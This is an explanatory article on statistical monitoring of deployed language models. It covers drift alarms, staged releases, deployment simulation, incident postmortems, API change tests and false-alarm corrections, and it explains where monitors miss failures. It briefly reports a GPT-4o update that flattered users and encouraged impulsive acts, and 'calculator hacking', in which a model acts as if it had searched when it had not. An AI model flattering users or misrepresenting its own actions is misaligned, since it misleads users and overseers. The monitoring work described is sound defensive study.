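Shin and colleagues tried their e-detector on the score margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team over eight seasons. They assumed only that no margin exceeded 80 points and that the team started with an average margin of −1 or worse. With a guaranteed average of 1,000 games between false alarms, the e-detector signalled an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team.

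The operator must still supply a baseline. If the true average is 10.6 failures a day and the bet assumes ten, the gamblers make money even when nothing is wrong, and the false-alarm guarantee no longer holds. A constant baseline causes the same problem if failures are normally more common on weekends than on weekdays. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) extends the framework to cases where the distributions before and after the change are both unknown.

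### Tracking the error rate of a deployed model

Some changes in traffic do not need an alarm. For example, users may start writing in a different style without causing the model to make more mistakes. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore test only whether the error rate has risen by more than a chosen tolerance. They calculate an upper confidence bound on the error rate from labelled data collected before release. As labels arrive after release, they update a lower bound that is valid at all times. The alarm sounds when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance, and the chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the monitor stays below a set level.

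They tested the method on image classifiers. One network had been trained to read clean handwritten digits, and the alarm was set to go off if its error rate rose by ten percentage points. Of the distortions they tried, only shifting the digits sideways or diagonally consistently triggered the alarm, although people can easily read shifted digits. Blurring the images or drawing a zigzag line across them did not.

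Because the alarm compares two bounds, the measured error rate must rise by more than the tolerance before the alarm sounds. In one simulation with a tolerance of five points, 1,000 labelled examples from before release put the upper bound about 2.5 points above the measured error rate. The lower bound after release therefore had to be about 7.5 points above that rate to trigger the alarm.

The method tracks the average error rate since release, so a long good record delays the alarm if the traffic later drifts. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy that starts a new test at every time step. It replaces the lifetime limit on the chance of a false alarm with a guarantee on the average run length, which is the average time until a false alarm. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes another method, which has a shorter expected delay when the harm is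 larger.

Human labels are the main expense. Zhang, Cai and colleagues reduce this expense in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) by combining the method with prediction-powered inference, which uses a few human labels to correct many machine labels. At each step, their monitor received one example with a true label and 15 with labels from another model. They allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, which is high.

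In the main language-model test, a small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, answered questions from several public benchmarks, and harder questions began to arrive at step 200. The average error rate passed the limit at step 280. The new monitor raised the alarm at around step 500, and the version that used only true labels at around step 530. The alarm came earlier with better labelling models, on average at step 509 with the weakest and step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1. In an image test, the error rate passed the limit at step 600, and the alarms came at steps 760 and 800. A third monitor that used no true labels never raised an alarm.

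Machine labels therefore shortened the delay by about 12% in the first comparison and 20% in the second. They can also lengthen it if the labelling model is poor. The corrected estimate can take more extreme values than a plain error rate, so the bound has to allow for a wider range, and a poor model does not reduce the variance enough to compensate. For a failure that occurs once in 100,000 messages, machine labels would help continuous checking as little as they help a single estimate.

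The glide tutorial uses the same method for its chatbot. The share of conversations with invented facts starts to climb after week 15, but the monitor doesn't raise an alarm until week 38, when the weekly rate is about 55%. The average since the start passes the 30% limit in week 25, so 13 weeks of the delay come from waiting for enough evidence and the rest from the averaging. The operator reviews only 20 conversations a week and accepts a 30% chance of ever having a false alarm. A stricter guarantee would delay the alarm further. The fresh weekly intervals first raise an alarm in week 10, five weeks before the rate starts to climb.

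### Choosing what people label

An operator can also reduce the number of labels needed by choosing which cases to label, but a sampling scheme that works well for a single estimate can work badly for a betting test. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) explains why. Suppose a developer bets that a new model is better than the old one, and a judge model is 99% sure that only the new one answered a certain question correctly. The usual scheme, *Neyman allocation*, rarely sends such a question to a human, and gives the label a large weight when it does. If the human then found that only the old model was right, a large bet would bankrupt the gambler. All bets therefore have to stay small, so the evidence grows slowly even if no such surprise occurs.

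In their experiments, Neyman allocation used more human labels when the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. Zhou and colleagues instead label each case with a probability at least proportional to how far its outcome could fall short of the gambler's expectations. An operator who wants to show that a failure rate is below a limit has a similar problem with unflagged messages, because a single failure found in a sparse sample of them would count as hundreds of thousands of failures.

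Detecting a *rise* is easier. In the running example, people review 2,000 flags a day, drawn at random from about a million, and normally confirm about 18. Because the draw is random, each reviewed flag has the same chance of being true, even if the traffic contains bursts. This gives the operator a probability model, which the half-stake bet did not need, and so allows a return to the faster likelihood-ratio bet. To allow for some day-to-day variation in the share of true flags, the operator can set the baseline at 1% instead of 0.9%. With the higher baseline, if real failures doubled, the logarithm of the gambler's wealth would grow by about 4.8 a day instead of 6.7, and an e-detector with a guaranteed average run length of 1,000 days would raise the alarm in about two days.

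## How can a change be detected after a model update?

An update is easier to monitor than an unannounced change because the operator knows its date. A CUSUM or an e-detector has to allow for a change on any day and can compare current data only with past data. After an update, the operator only has to test whether the new version fails more often than the old one, and can run both at the same time. A school holiday or a viral prompt then affects both versions, so its effect on the comparison largely cancels out.

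Let $p_1$ be the old version's failure rate and $p_2$ the higher rate that the operator wants to be able to detect. For rare failures, the number of labelled interactions needed from each version is about

$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2\,(p_1+p_2)}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

The two $z$ values come from the bell curve. In a test that looks only for a rise, $z_\alpha$ is 1.645 for a 5% chance of a false alarm. For an 80% chance of detecting a real rise to $p_2$, called the test's *power*, $z_\beta$ is 0.842. To tell one failure per 100,000 from two, the operator needs

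$$n = \frac{6.18 \times 0.00003}{0.00001^2} \approx 1{,}850{,}000$$

labels per version. Among that many, the operator can expect about 19 failures from the old version and 37 from the new one if its rate has doubled. The table shows how the requirement varies.

| Old rate per 100,000 | New rate per 100,000 | Labels per version |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 18,500 |
| 1 | 5 | 230,000 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.85 million |
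| 1 | 1.5 | 6.2 million |
| 1 | 1.1 | 130 million |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 1.85 billion |

These numbers are based on error-free labels. In the running example, reviewers who read 2,000 random messages a day would need about five years to label 3.7 million. The detector's flags are plentiful but noisier than reviewers' labels. Distinguishing the two rates using raw flags takes about 155 million messages per version, or under a third of a day's traffic for both versions combined.

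That comparison is fair only if the detector makes false positives equally often on both versions. If, for instance, the new model adds more overdose warnings to harmless answers, a tiny rise in false positives can again look like a doubling of real failures. To check, reviewers can read about 2,100 randomly chosen flags from each version, which is enough to detect a real doubling and takes roughly two days. They will still miss any failures in the new version that are worded in a way the detector does not recognise.

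### Releasing in stages

In a *staged release*, the operator first gives the new version to a small share of users and enlarges the share if nothing goes wrong. In the running example, 1% of users send about 10 million messages a day, and the detector flags about 10,000 of them, more than the reviewers can read. If the new version fails twice as often, it causes about 100 extra failures a day at this stage, compared with 10,000 after a full release. Starting with 0.01% of users would limit the harm further but produce only about 100 flags a day, so collecting 2,100 flags would take three weeks.

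The operator should assign users to the versions at random. Volunteers are likely to be more experienced or more adventurous than other users, so their failure rate is a poor guide to everyone else's. Assigning whole users is usually better than assigning single messages, because a conversation that switches between versions can't be counted towards either one. The disadvantage is that all of one user's retries count towards the same version. If failures come in bursts of five, comparing failure rates of 1 and 2 per 100,000 takes about 9.3 million labels per version instead of 1.85 million, unless the operator counts each user only once.

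An operator who checks the results every day also needs a stopping rule that allows for repeated looks. If both versions get equal traffic, a simple bet is enough. When the versions are equally safe, each confirmed failure is equally likely to come from either one. When the new version fails twice as often, each failure has a two-thirds chance of coming from it. The operator therefore starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and multiplies it by 4/3 for each failure of the new version and by 2/3 for each failure of the old one. The operator stops the release if the stake reaches 20, which has at most a 5% chance of ever happening when the new version is no worse. Detecting a doubled failure rate takes about 55 confirmed failures on average, about as many as the fixed test expects to see. The bet doesn't use a baseline, so errors in the baseline cannot cause a false alarm.

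A second rule has to determine when the release may expand. The absence of an alarm after a small stage is only weak evidence that the failure rate hasn't risen, because even at a doubled rate of 2 per 100,000, the first 100,000 messages contain no failures 14% of the time. The operator should therefore set a minimum number of labels for each stage, as well as a number of days.

### A changed model or changed users

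The operator can use fewer labels by dropping the old version and comparing the new one with the old version's past rate. If the operator knew that rate exactly, about 800,000 labels of the new version would be enough to detect a doubling, instead of 3.7 million in total. But the comparison would then also include any changes in who uses the service and what they ask, which can cause a large error. Williams and colleagues found that, for the median category, week-to-week shifts within one model's deployment were larger than the changes from one model to the next, though new instructions may partly explain the weekly shifts.

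The mix of users can strongly affect a rate. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin", a word its models overused, rose by 175% in ChatGPT after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company later found that the optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all goblin mentions. Goblin mentions were therefore about 78 times as common per response with that personality as without it. If the personality's share of responses had grown from 2.5% to 5%, the overall rate would have risen by 66% with no change to any model.

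An operator can correct for such a shift by calculating the failure rate in each group of users and combining the rates in fixed proportions. This works only for differences recorded in the log. Keeping a small random group of users on the old version for some weeks after the release is safer because it also accounts for unrecorded differences. However, this comparison does not show how people adapt to the new version over the longer term, for example by trusting it with harder tasks.

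Sometimes a system and the way people use it change together. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI's Codex team investigated complaints that its coding agent had got worse. The team found changes in use and some small faults, but no single large fault. People were connecting more external tools, and a growing share of sessions ran long enough for the agent to summarise the conversation and restart from the summary, which reduced accuracy. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug made the agent switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The product's main metrics had shown no immediate sign of a problem.

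### Forecasting failure rates before release

An operator can hold the users' side of a conversation fixed by replaying old conversations with the new model. In June 2026, OpenAI published a version of this method under the name *deployment simulation*. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. They draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model. They keep each one up to a certain user message and delete everything after it.
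2. The new model writes the next answer.
3. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. A detector with fixed instructions labels the answers for each known category. The share of positive labels is the forecast.
5. After the release, the same detector labels real traffic, and the team compares the result with the forecast.

The main test covered 20 categories of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4, using real traffic from the second and third weeks after its release. The team registered its forecasts publicly before the launch but revised them afterwards, when it had made the simulation more realistic. Nobody on the team had looked at the real outcomes by then, so the revised forecasts were blind even though they were made after the release. The team also applied the method to three earlier releases in hindsight.

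The simulation's best result was in predicting the direction of large changes. Across three transitions between models, the rate of a category of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction in 12 of them (92%), while OpenAI's older test set of prompts that had previously drawn bad answers was right in seven. Three of the test set's six errors were about extremism, where it could not show a change because no model had given an unsafe answer to any test prompt. With only 13 cases, the 92% has a 95% interval of about 64% to nearly 100%, even if the cases are independent. When small changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the test set in 16.

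The forecasts of exact rates were less accurate. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5 times, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically lead to a forecast of about 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were about ten times as big. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure failures rarer than one in 200,000 messages, which is only half the failure rate in the running example.

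For GPT-5.4, the simulation also failed to beat a simple forecast that every rate would stay the same as with the previous model. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the observed counts. The simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average, and the test gave a p-value of 0.66. Many rates had hardly changed, which favours a forecast of no change. Among the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer in 8. A forecast of no change can be accurate on average, but it is useless for deciding whether to release a model because it never predicts that a failure will become more common.

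The scoring rule also gives most of the weight to common failures. The category for facts the model knowingly made up affected the average about 70 times as much as the extremism category did, so the overall result is weak evidence, in either direction, about the rarest categories.

The forecast was worst for *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2. In a sample of about 700,000 answers, that means 246 cases instead of 12, a difference far too large to be chance. The previous model's rate of 11.0 would have been closer.

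To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The users' messages are the right ones in that test, so any difference from the real rate must come from the simulated environment. Most of the large errors came from the environment. If it had been perfect, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so changes in what users wrote mattered less. They suspect the cause was the software they used to generate the answers, which differed from the production software and has since been changed.

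A large reported change can be based on very few labelled failures. Extremist content rose from 0.8 per 100,000 answers with GPT-5.2 to 4.6 with GPT-5.4, the largest relative increase among the disallowed-content categories. The GPT-5.2 sample contained about 200,000 conversations, with one labelled answer in each, so the first rate represents about two cases. The second represents about 32. If the counts were exactly two and 32, a 95% interval for the true increase would run from about 1.2 to 39 times. An increase is likely, but the reported figure of 5.6 times depends on a couple of labels, and one detector error among them would change it greatly.

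Calculator hacking also provides the best evidence for the audit in the third step. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues later found that auditing a simulated release would have revealed it before the model's release. They call this evidence limited because it concerns a single, fairly common behaviour. The same kind of audit on GPT-5.4's real traffic found no new type, so they could put an upper bound on types nobody had seen.

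Replaying an agent is harder because its answer depends on files, websites and programs that have changed since the original run. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. For a trial with 120,000 coding-agent runs from OpenAI employees, the team used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. They then used a third model to tell real runs from simulated ones. At first, it mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the simulating model had access to the original run, the code as it stood at the time and a database of past tool responses, among other aids, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

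### Updates that went wrong without an alarm

OpenAI had random testing and a staged release in place when an update made GPT-4o markedly sycophantic in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began the full release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Engineers changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

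Before the launch, standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who had the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy, so no count could have crossed an alarm threshold, and the company chose the positive numbers over the testers' impressions.

A larger A/B test would probably not have caught the sycophancy in OpenAI's update. The test measured approval, partly through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often approve of flattery. The update had also added those ratings as a reward in training, so the test partly measured what the model had been trained to improve. A control chart of negative ratings might even have shown an improvement. The testing lacked a sycophancy detector run on both versions. OpenAI has since promised to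 add such evaluations and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results look good.

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic unintentionally changed the behaviour of its Claude models. The company's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs in the systems that run the models. From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer conversations. From 25 August, a second bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A third, in the software that compiles the model for Google's chips, sometimes removed the most probable next word from consideration. According to its public incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic opened an investigation in early September, about four weeks after the first bug appeared.

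The first bug initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic then increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). User complaints jumped on 29 August, the day of that change, but Anthropic had no system for linking them to recent infrastructure changes. Its evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Each bug also produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the reports seemed contradictory.

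The overall failure rate may barely change even when failures rise sharply among a small share of requests. Suppose that misrouting had doubled a failure with a normal rate of 1 in 100,000. If 0.8% of requests were affected, the overall rate would rise by 0.8%. By the sample-size formula, detecting that rise would take about 19 billion error-free labels before the change and as many after it. If 16% were affected, it would take 52 million in each period. Comparing the misrouted requests with the others would take 1.85 million from each group. An operator should therefore record which server, chip type and software version handled each request, and compare failure rates between them. The share affected also depends on whether the operator counts requests or users. Routing was "sticky", so a user's later messages tended to go to the same wrong server, and about 30% of the people using Claude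 Code, the company's coding agent, had at least one misrouted message during the incident.

The foreign characters would have been the easiest fault to catch automatically. A simple program can look for Thai script in answers to English questions, and because such answers are rare in normal traffic, even a modest number would stand out. Anthropic has added such a check to its release process and decided to run quality tests continuously on its production systems.

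A similar episode followed in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three deliberate changes:

- On 4 March, the company reduced the default amount of reasoning to make responses faster.
- On 26 March, a change meant to clear old reasoning once, after an idle hour, began to clear it on every turn, which made the agent forgetful.
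- On 16 April, a new instruction to write shorter answers reduced the quality of code.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that people reported very different symptoms depending on when they used the product and which features they used. The date of every change was known, but the combined effect looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic says early complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. The instruction to be brief had passed several weeks of internal testing. One evaluation showed a 3% drop only after engineers used a wider set of evaluations and removed the instructions line by line. Two unrelated experiments made the memory bug hard to reproduce at first. One of them, a change in how the product displays the model's reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions.

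In response, Anthropic promised gradual releases and *soak periods*, in which a change runs for a while before it goes further, for any change that might reduce the quality of answers. It also wants more employees to use exactly the version that customers have. Both measures address weaknesses in this case, but a gradual release helps only if someone measures the right outcome during it, as GPT-4o had shown a year earlier. The goblins are a milder example of the same problem, since the rise was easy to measure once a researcher who had noticed a few of them asked for a count.

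### Testing a service from outside

Customers who reach a model through an API cannot see its traffic or its internal settings. They can still send it the same prompts at different times and test whether the answers come from the same probability distribution. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) does this with a measure called the *maximum mean discrepancy*. Let $k$ be a score for how similar two answers are, $x$ and $x'$ two answers from the first period, and $y$ and $y'$ two from the second. Then

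$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average. If nothing has changed, answers from different periods are as similar to each other as answers from the same period, and the result is zero apart from chance. The similarity score can be based on the number of positions at which two texts have different characters. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the same idea to agents by comparing which tool the model chooses in a set of standard situations.

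If the model's weights are public, a customer can run a trusted copy and compare the service with it. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test that takes one answer from the service and about 100 from the copy, then ranks the service's answer among the copy's by the probability the copy assigns to each. If the two models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so the ranks from many prompts will be spread roughly evenly.

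Comparing whole answers every hour is expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a cheaper method that sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token in return, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These log probabilities vary slightly even when the model stays the same, partly because a server processes several customers' requests together. The test therefore compares the old and new averages over repeated requests. It then randomly shuffles the results between the old and new groups many times to see how often chance alone would produce as large a difference.

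This method had an area under the ROC curve of 0.915 on small, deliberate modifications of five open models, compared with 0.670 for comparing whole answers and 0.878 for a set of algebra questions. Checking one service every hour for a year would cost about $0.14 with this method, $146 with whole answers and $332 with the algebra questions. But only 23% of the services reachable through OpenRouter, a large gateway to language models, supplied the probabilities the method needs.

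*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect small changes to a model from its answers alone. The method sets the model's *temperature*, which controls the randomness of its choices, to the lowest value. The model then normally returns its most probable token every time, and a slight change to the model doesn't alter the answer. For a few prompts, however, two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place, and the answer varies between identical requests. A tiny change to the model can break the tie, after which the same token comes back every time. Chauvin and colleagues prove that, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio for a small change falls to zero for ordinary prompts. When there is an exact tie, the ratio grows without limit for nearly all small changes.

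To find such prompts, they send many random ones three times each and keep those that produce more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests for most of the commercial services they tested. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier ones that rely on the answers alone. The team tried it on 131 services from 34 providers.

False alarms are a serious problem for hourly tests because real changes are rare. The log-probability study estimated that services at six providers changed between 0.8 and 2.2 times a year on average, depending on the provider. Testing a service every hour at the 5% level would produce about 440 false alarms a year, compared with one or two real changes, so hourly testing needs a much stricter threshold.

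These tests can also miss a fault that affects only some of the traffic. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, as with Anthropic's first bug, a test that sends one request an hour would reach one of those servers about once every five days, and a single odd result would look like noise. A test that does detect a change cannot show whether the model has become more or less dangerous or has only moved to different hardware.

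Outsiders have to collect and label answers to learn about failures. Williams and colleagues tried this by replaying 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, with three OpenAI models. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent private traffic. The forecasts from public conversations were right about which of two models was safer 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 answers, a sample of this size contains about one case per model, so an outsider could not detect even a doubling of the failure rate with it.

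## How can thousands of failure categories and user groups be watched at once?

An operator who tracks every combination of 50 failure categories, 40 languages and 5 products has 50 × 40 × 5 = 10,000 *streams*, each a sequence of daily counts for one category in one group of users. If each stream has a 1% chance of a false alarm on a normal day, the operator can expect 100 false alarms a day. If ten streams have really changed and the tests catch all ten, about 91% of the day's alarms are still false, for the same reason that most flags are false when failures are rare.

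Running many control charts at once also multiplies false alarms. Ten thousand CUSUM charts, each with an average run length of 1,000 days between false alarms, together produce an average of ten false alarms a day. To get only one a month, each chart would need an average run length of 300,000 days, or more than 800 years. A few old logs don't contain enough data to set such a threshold. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) reports a simulation of 12 independent charts with thresholds just high enough to avoid any false alarm on two healthy calibration series. On new healthy data, individual charts raised false alarms 4% to 58% of the time, and at least one of the 12 did so 98.5% of the time.

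As with Anthropic's misrouted requests, the overall failure rate can hide a serious problem in one group. In the running example, suppose that one language accounts for 0.1% of traffic, or a million messages a day, and normally has ten of the 10,000 daily failures. If a bad translation of the safety instructions raises its failure rate fivefold, the overall count rises by only 40, to 10,040, which is less than the chance variation of about 100 a day. A chart of the overall count with limits at three standard deviations would alarm about once in 200 days. If the language is monitored separately, the jump from ten failures to 50 is unmistakable on the first day, at least with an error-free detector.

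Engineers at Meta face both problems when they look for software changes that waste computing power. Wang, Chow and colleagues (2025) explain in *Detecting Tiny Performance Regressions at Hyperscale* that a 0.005% rise in a service's total processor use is almost impossible to see. But if the rise comes from one subroutine that accounts for 0.1% of the total, that subroutine's own use rises by 5%. Standard change-point methods would still give false alarms 99.7% of the time in Meta's systems, because server failures, load spikes and maintenance constantly disturb the measurements.

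Splitting the data also creates false alarms when something moves from one category to another. Wang and colleagues found that 34% of the apparent increases in single subroutines came from programmers moving code between subroutines. An AI service has the same problem if new detector instructions move some answers from "dangerous medical advice" to "self-harm". Meta's system checks the combined total one level up and drops the alarm if that total has hardly changed. It also merges alarms that probably have the same cause, since one faulty change can disturb hundreds of measurements.

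### Limiting false alarms, or the share of them

The simplest correction is named after Carlo Bonferroni. To keep the chance of *any* false alarm below 5%, the operator divides 5% by the number of tests. With 10,000 streams, the chance of a false alarm in each one is limited to 0.0005% a day. For a stream that averages ten failures a day, this raises the alarm threshold to 28 failures, from 19 at the 1% level. The higher threshold cuts the chance of detecting a doubled failure rate on any one day from 62% to 5%, but a fivefold rise still sets off the alarm almost every time.

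Bonferroni's argument is that the chance of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. This holds however the streams depend on one another, and it applies to missed failures as well as false alarms. Williams and colleagues used it when they audited GPT-5.4's traffic for new types of misbehaviour. They fixed the maximum number of new types in advance, allowed a 5% chance of missing at least one sufficiently common type, and divided that 5% equally among the types.

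In 1979, Sture Holm published a refinement of Bonferroni's method that gives the same guarantee and never raises fewer alarms. The operator calculates each test's p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if nothing has changed, and ranks them from smallest to largest. The smallest must meet Bonferroni's limit. If it does, the operator divides the 5% by one fewer test to get the limit for the next p-value, and continues until one fails. The limit can rise after each alarm because a true alarm leaves one fewer stream that could cause a false one, while a false alarm has already broken the guarantee.

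In 1995 Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed controlling the *false discovery rate* instead, the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. If $R$ is the number of alarms and $V$ the number of false ones,

$$\text{FDR} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{V}{\max(R,1)}\right]$$

A day without alarms counts as zero. To keep the false discovery rate at or below 5% across $m$ tests, the operator compares the $k$-th smallest p-value with a limit of $0.05 \times k/m$. The operator then finds the *last* rank at which the p-value meets its limit and raises an alarm for that stream and every stream with a smaller p-value. The table applies all three methods to ten invented p-values.

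| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.0031 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.0058 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.0210 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.0240 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.0410 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.0900 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.2700 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
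| 9 | 0.5200 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.8300 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |
| **Alarms** | | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Without correction, six streams would alarm at the 5% level. Under Benjamini-Hochberg, the fourth stream's p-value of 0.0210 is above its own limit of 0.020, but the stream still alarms because the fifth meets its limit. *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (Robertson, Wason and Ramdas, 2022) explains the reasoning behind the rule. If the operator alarms on every p-value up to 0.024, ten unchanged streams would produce at most 0.24 false alarms on average. There are five alarms, so the estimated share of false alarms is 0.24/5, or 4.8%. Adding the sixth stream would raise it to 0.41/6, or 6.8%.

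When no stream has changed, every alarm is false, so the false discovery rate is the chance of having any alarm. In that case, Benjamini-Hochberg is about as strict as Bonferroni. It becomes more lenient when many streams have changed, because about five false alarms among 95 true ones still keep the false discovery rate near 5%.

Bonferroni or Holm suits a short list of severe categories where an alarm has drastic consequences, such as suspending a feature. Benjamini-Hochberg suits exploratory categories, where an alarm only puts a stream on a reviewer's list and one wasted investigation in 20 is acceptable. Ranking both kinds together is unwise because nineteen obvious changes in harmless categories would loosen the limit enough to let through a doubtful alarm about help with weapons, while the overall share of false alarms still looked acceptable. Severe categories should have a separate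 error budget, which also keeps their number of tests small.

### Tests that keep arriving

Benjamini-Hochberg needs all the p-values at once. An operator can collect and rank 10,000 of them every evening, but the guarantee then covers each evening separately. On a day when no stream has changed, the chance of a false alarm is still up to 5%, or about 18 days a year. If only six streams change in that year, roughly three quarters of the alarms can be false, even though the operator controlled the false discovery rate at 5% every day.

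*Online* methods control the rate over the whole sequence of tests. They treat the permitted error as money in an account. Each test costs something, and each alarm earns some of it back, because one more alarm in the denominator leaves room for more false ones in the numerator. In the improved version of *LORD*, a widely used method of this kind, the limit for test $t$ is

$$\alpha_t = w_0\gamma_t + (\alpha-w_0)\gamma_{t-\tau_1} + \alpha\sum_{j\ge2}\gamma_{t-\tau_j}$$

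Here $w_0$ is the opening balance, $\alpha$ is the target rate, $\tau_j$ is the time of the $j$-th alarm, and $\gamma$ is a spending schedule that adds up to 1. Terms for alarms that have not happened yet are zero. With a target of 5%, an opening balance of 2.5% and the schedule $\gamma_j = 1/(j(j+1))$, the limit is 0.0125 for the first test and 0.0000025 for the hundredth. If the hundredth test raises an alarm, the limit for the next one returns to just over 0.0125.

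*SAFFRON* (2018) introduced a more efficient variant that estimates how much of the false-alarm allowance was used on tests where nothing had changed. In simulations by Robertson and colleagues, SAFFRON found more real effects than LORD only when these made up more than about 5% of the tests. Real changes are rarer than that in most failure monitoring, so the advantage doesn't apply there. Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues (2021), in *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series*, found that both methods lose nearly all their power when real anomalies are very rare. During a long quiet period the allowance runs out, and the limits become so strict that the method misses the next real change, a problem statisticians call *alpha-death*. With the schedule above, 10,000 streams and no alarms, the limit would fall to about 1 in 40 trillion after 100 days.

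Rebjock and colleagues prevent this by giving less weight to older alarms and to past use of the error allowance. Both lose weight at a constant rate, so the limit never falls below a fixed minimum. The guarantee then covers only a weighted average in which recent alarms count most, but that is probably what the operator of a permanent service cares about.

The standard proofs for LORD and SAFFRON also require independent p-values, but tests of the same stream on consecutive days often share data. *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON Under Positive, Local Dependence* (2021) extends the guarantee to tests that are positively related to their neighbours in the sequence, but not to every kind of dependence.

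### Streams that overlap

Streams depend on one another whenever they count the same interactions or have the same cause. One bad answer about self-harm in Portuguese counts in the streams for Portuguese, for self-harm and for the combination of the two. The original Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee holds for independent streams and for certain kinds of positive dependence. In *False discovery rate control with e-values*, Wang and Ramdas (2020) replaced the p-values with e-values, measures of evidence that average at most 1 when nothing has changed, and obtained a guarantee that holds under any kind of dependence.

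Their rule, *e-BH*, ranks the e-values from largest to smallest and finds the last rank $k$ at which the e-value is at least $m/(\alpha k)$. *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (2022) notes that this is the Benjamini-Hochberg rule applied to one divided by each e-value. With 10,000 streams ($m$) and a target of 5% ($\alpha$), a single alarm needs an e-value of at least 200,000, but if 100 streams alarm together, each needs at least 2,000.

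To prove this, suppose $R$ streams alarm. Each has an e-value $e$ of at least $m/(\alpha R)$, so $1/R$ is at most $\alpha e/m$. The false share is the sum of $1/R$ over the false alarms, so it is at most $\alpha/m$ times the sum of the e-values of the unchanged streams. Each of those e-values has an expected value of at most 1, and there are at most $m$ of them, so the expected false share is at most $\alpha$. This holds even if the streams are dependent, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values.

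The e-BH procedure often raises fewer alarms than it safely could. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) points out that the procedure's actual false discovery rate is often much lower than the target, and that it makes fewer true detections as a result.

Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, measured how correcting for multiple tests affects a search for unknown behaviour patterns in AI models. A language model proposed hypotheses about a target model, such as that it draws orange cats more than a stated share of the time, and queried the target to test them. With existing methods that make no correction, 40% to 95% of the reported patterns were false. The team then used half the queries to find candidate patterns and the other half to retest them, and applied e-BH to the results. This reduced the false share to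 about the target of 10%, but the methods found 36% fewer true patterns on average for the same number of queries.

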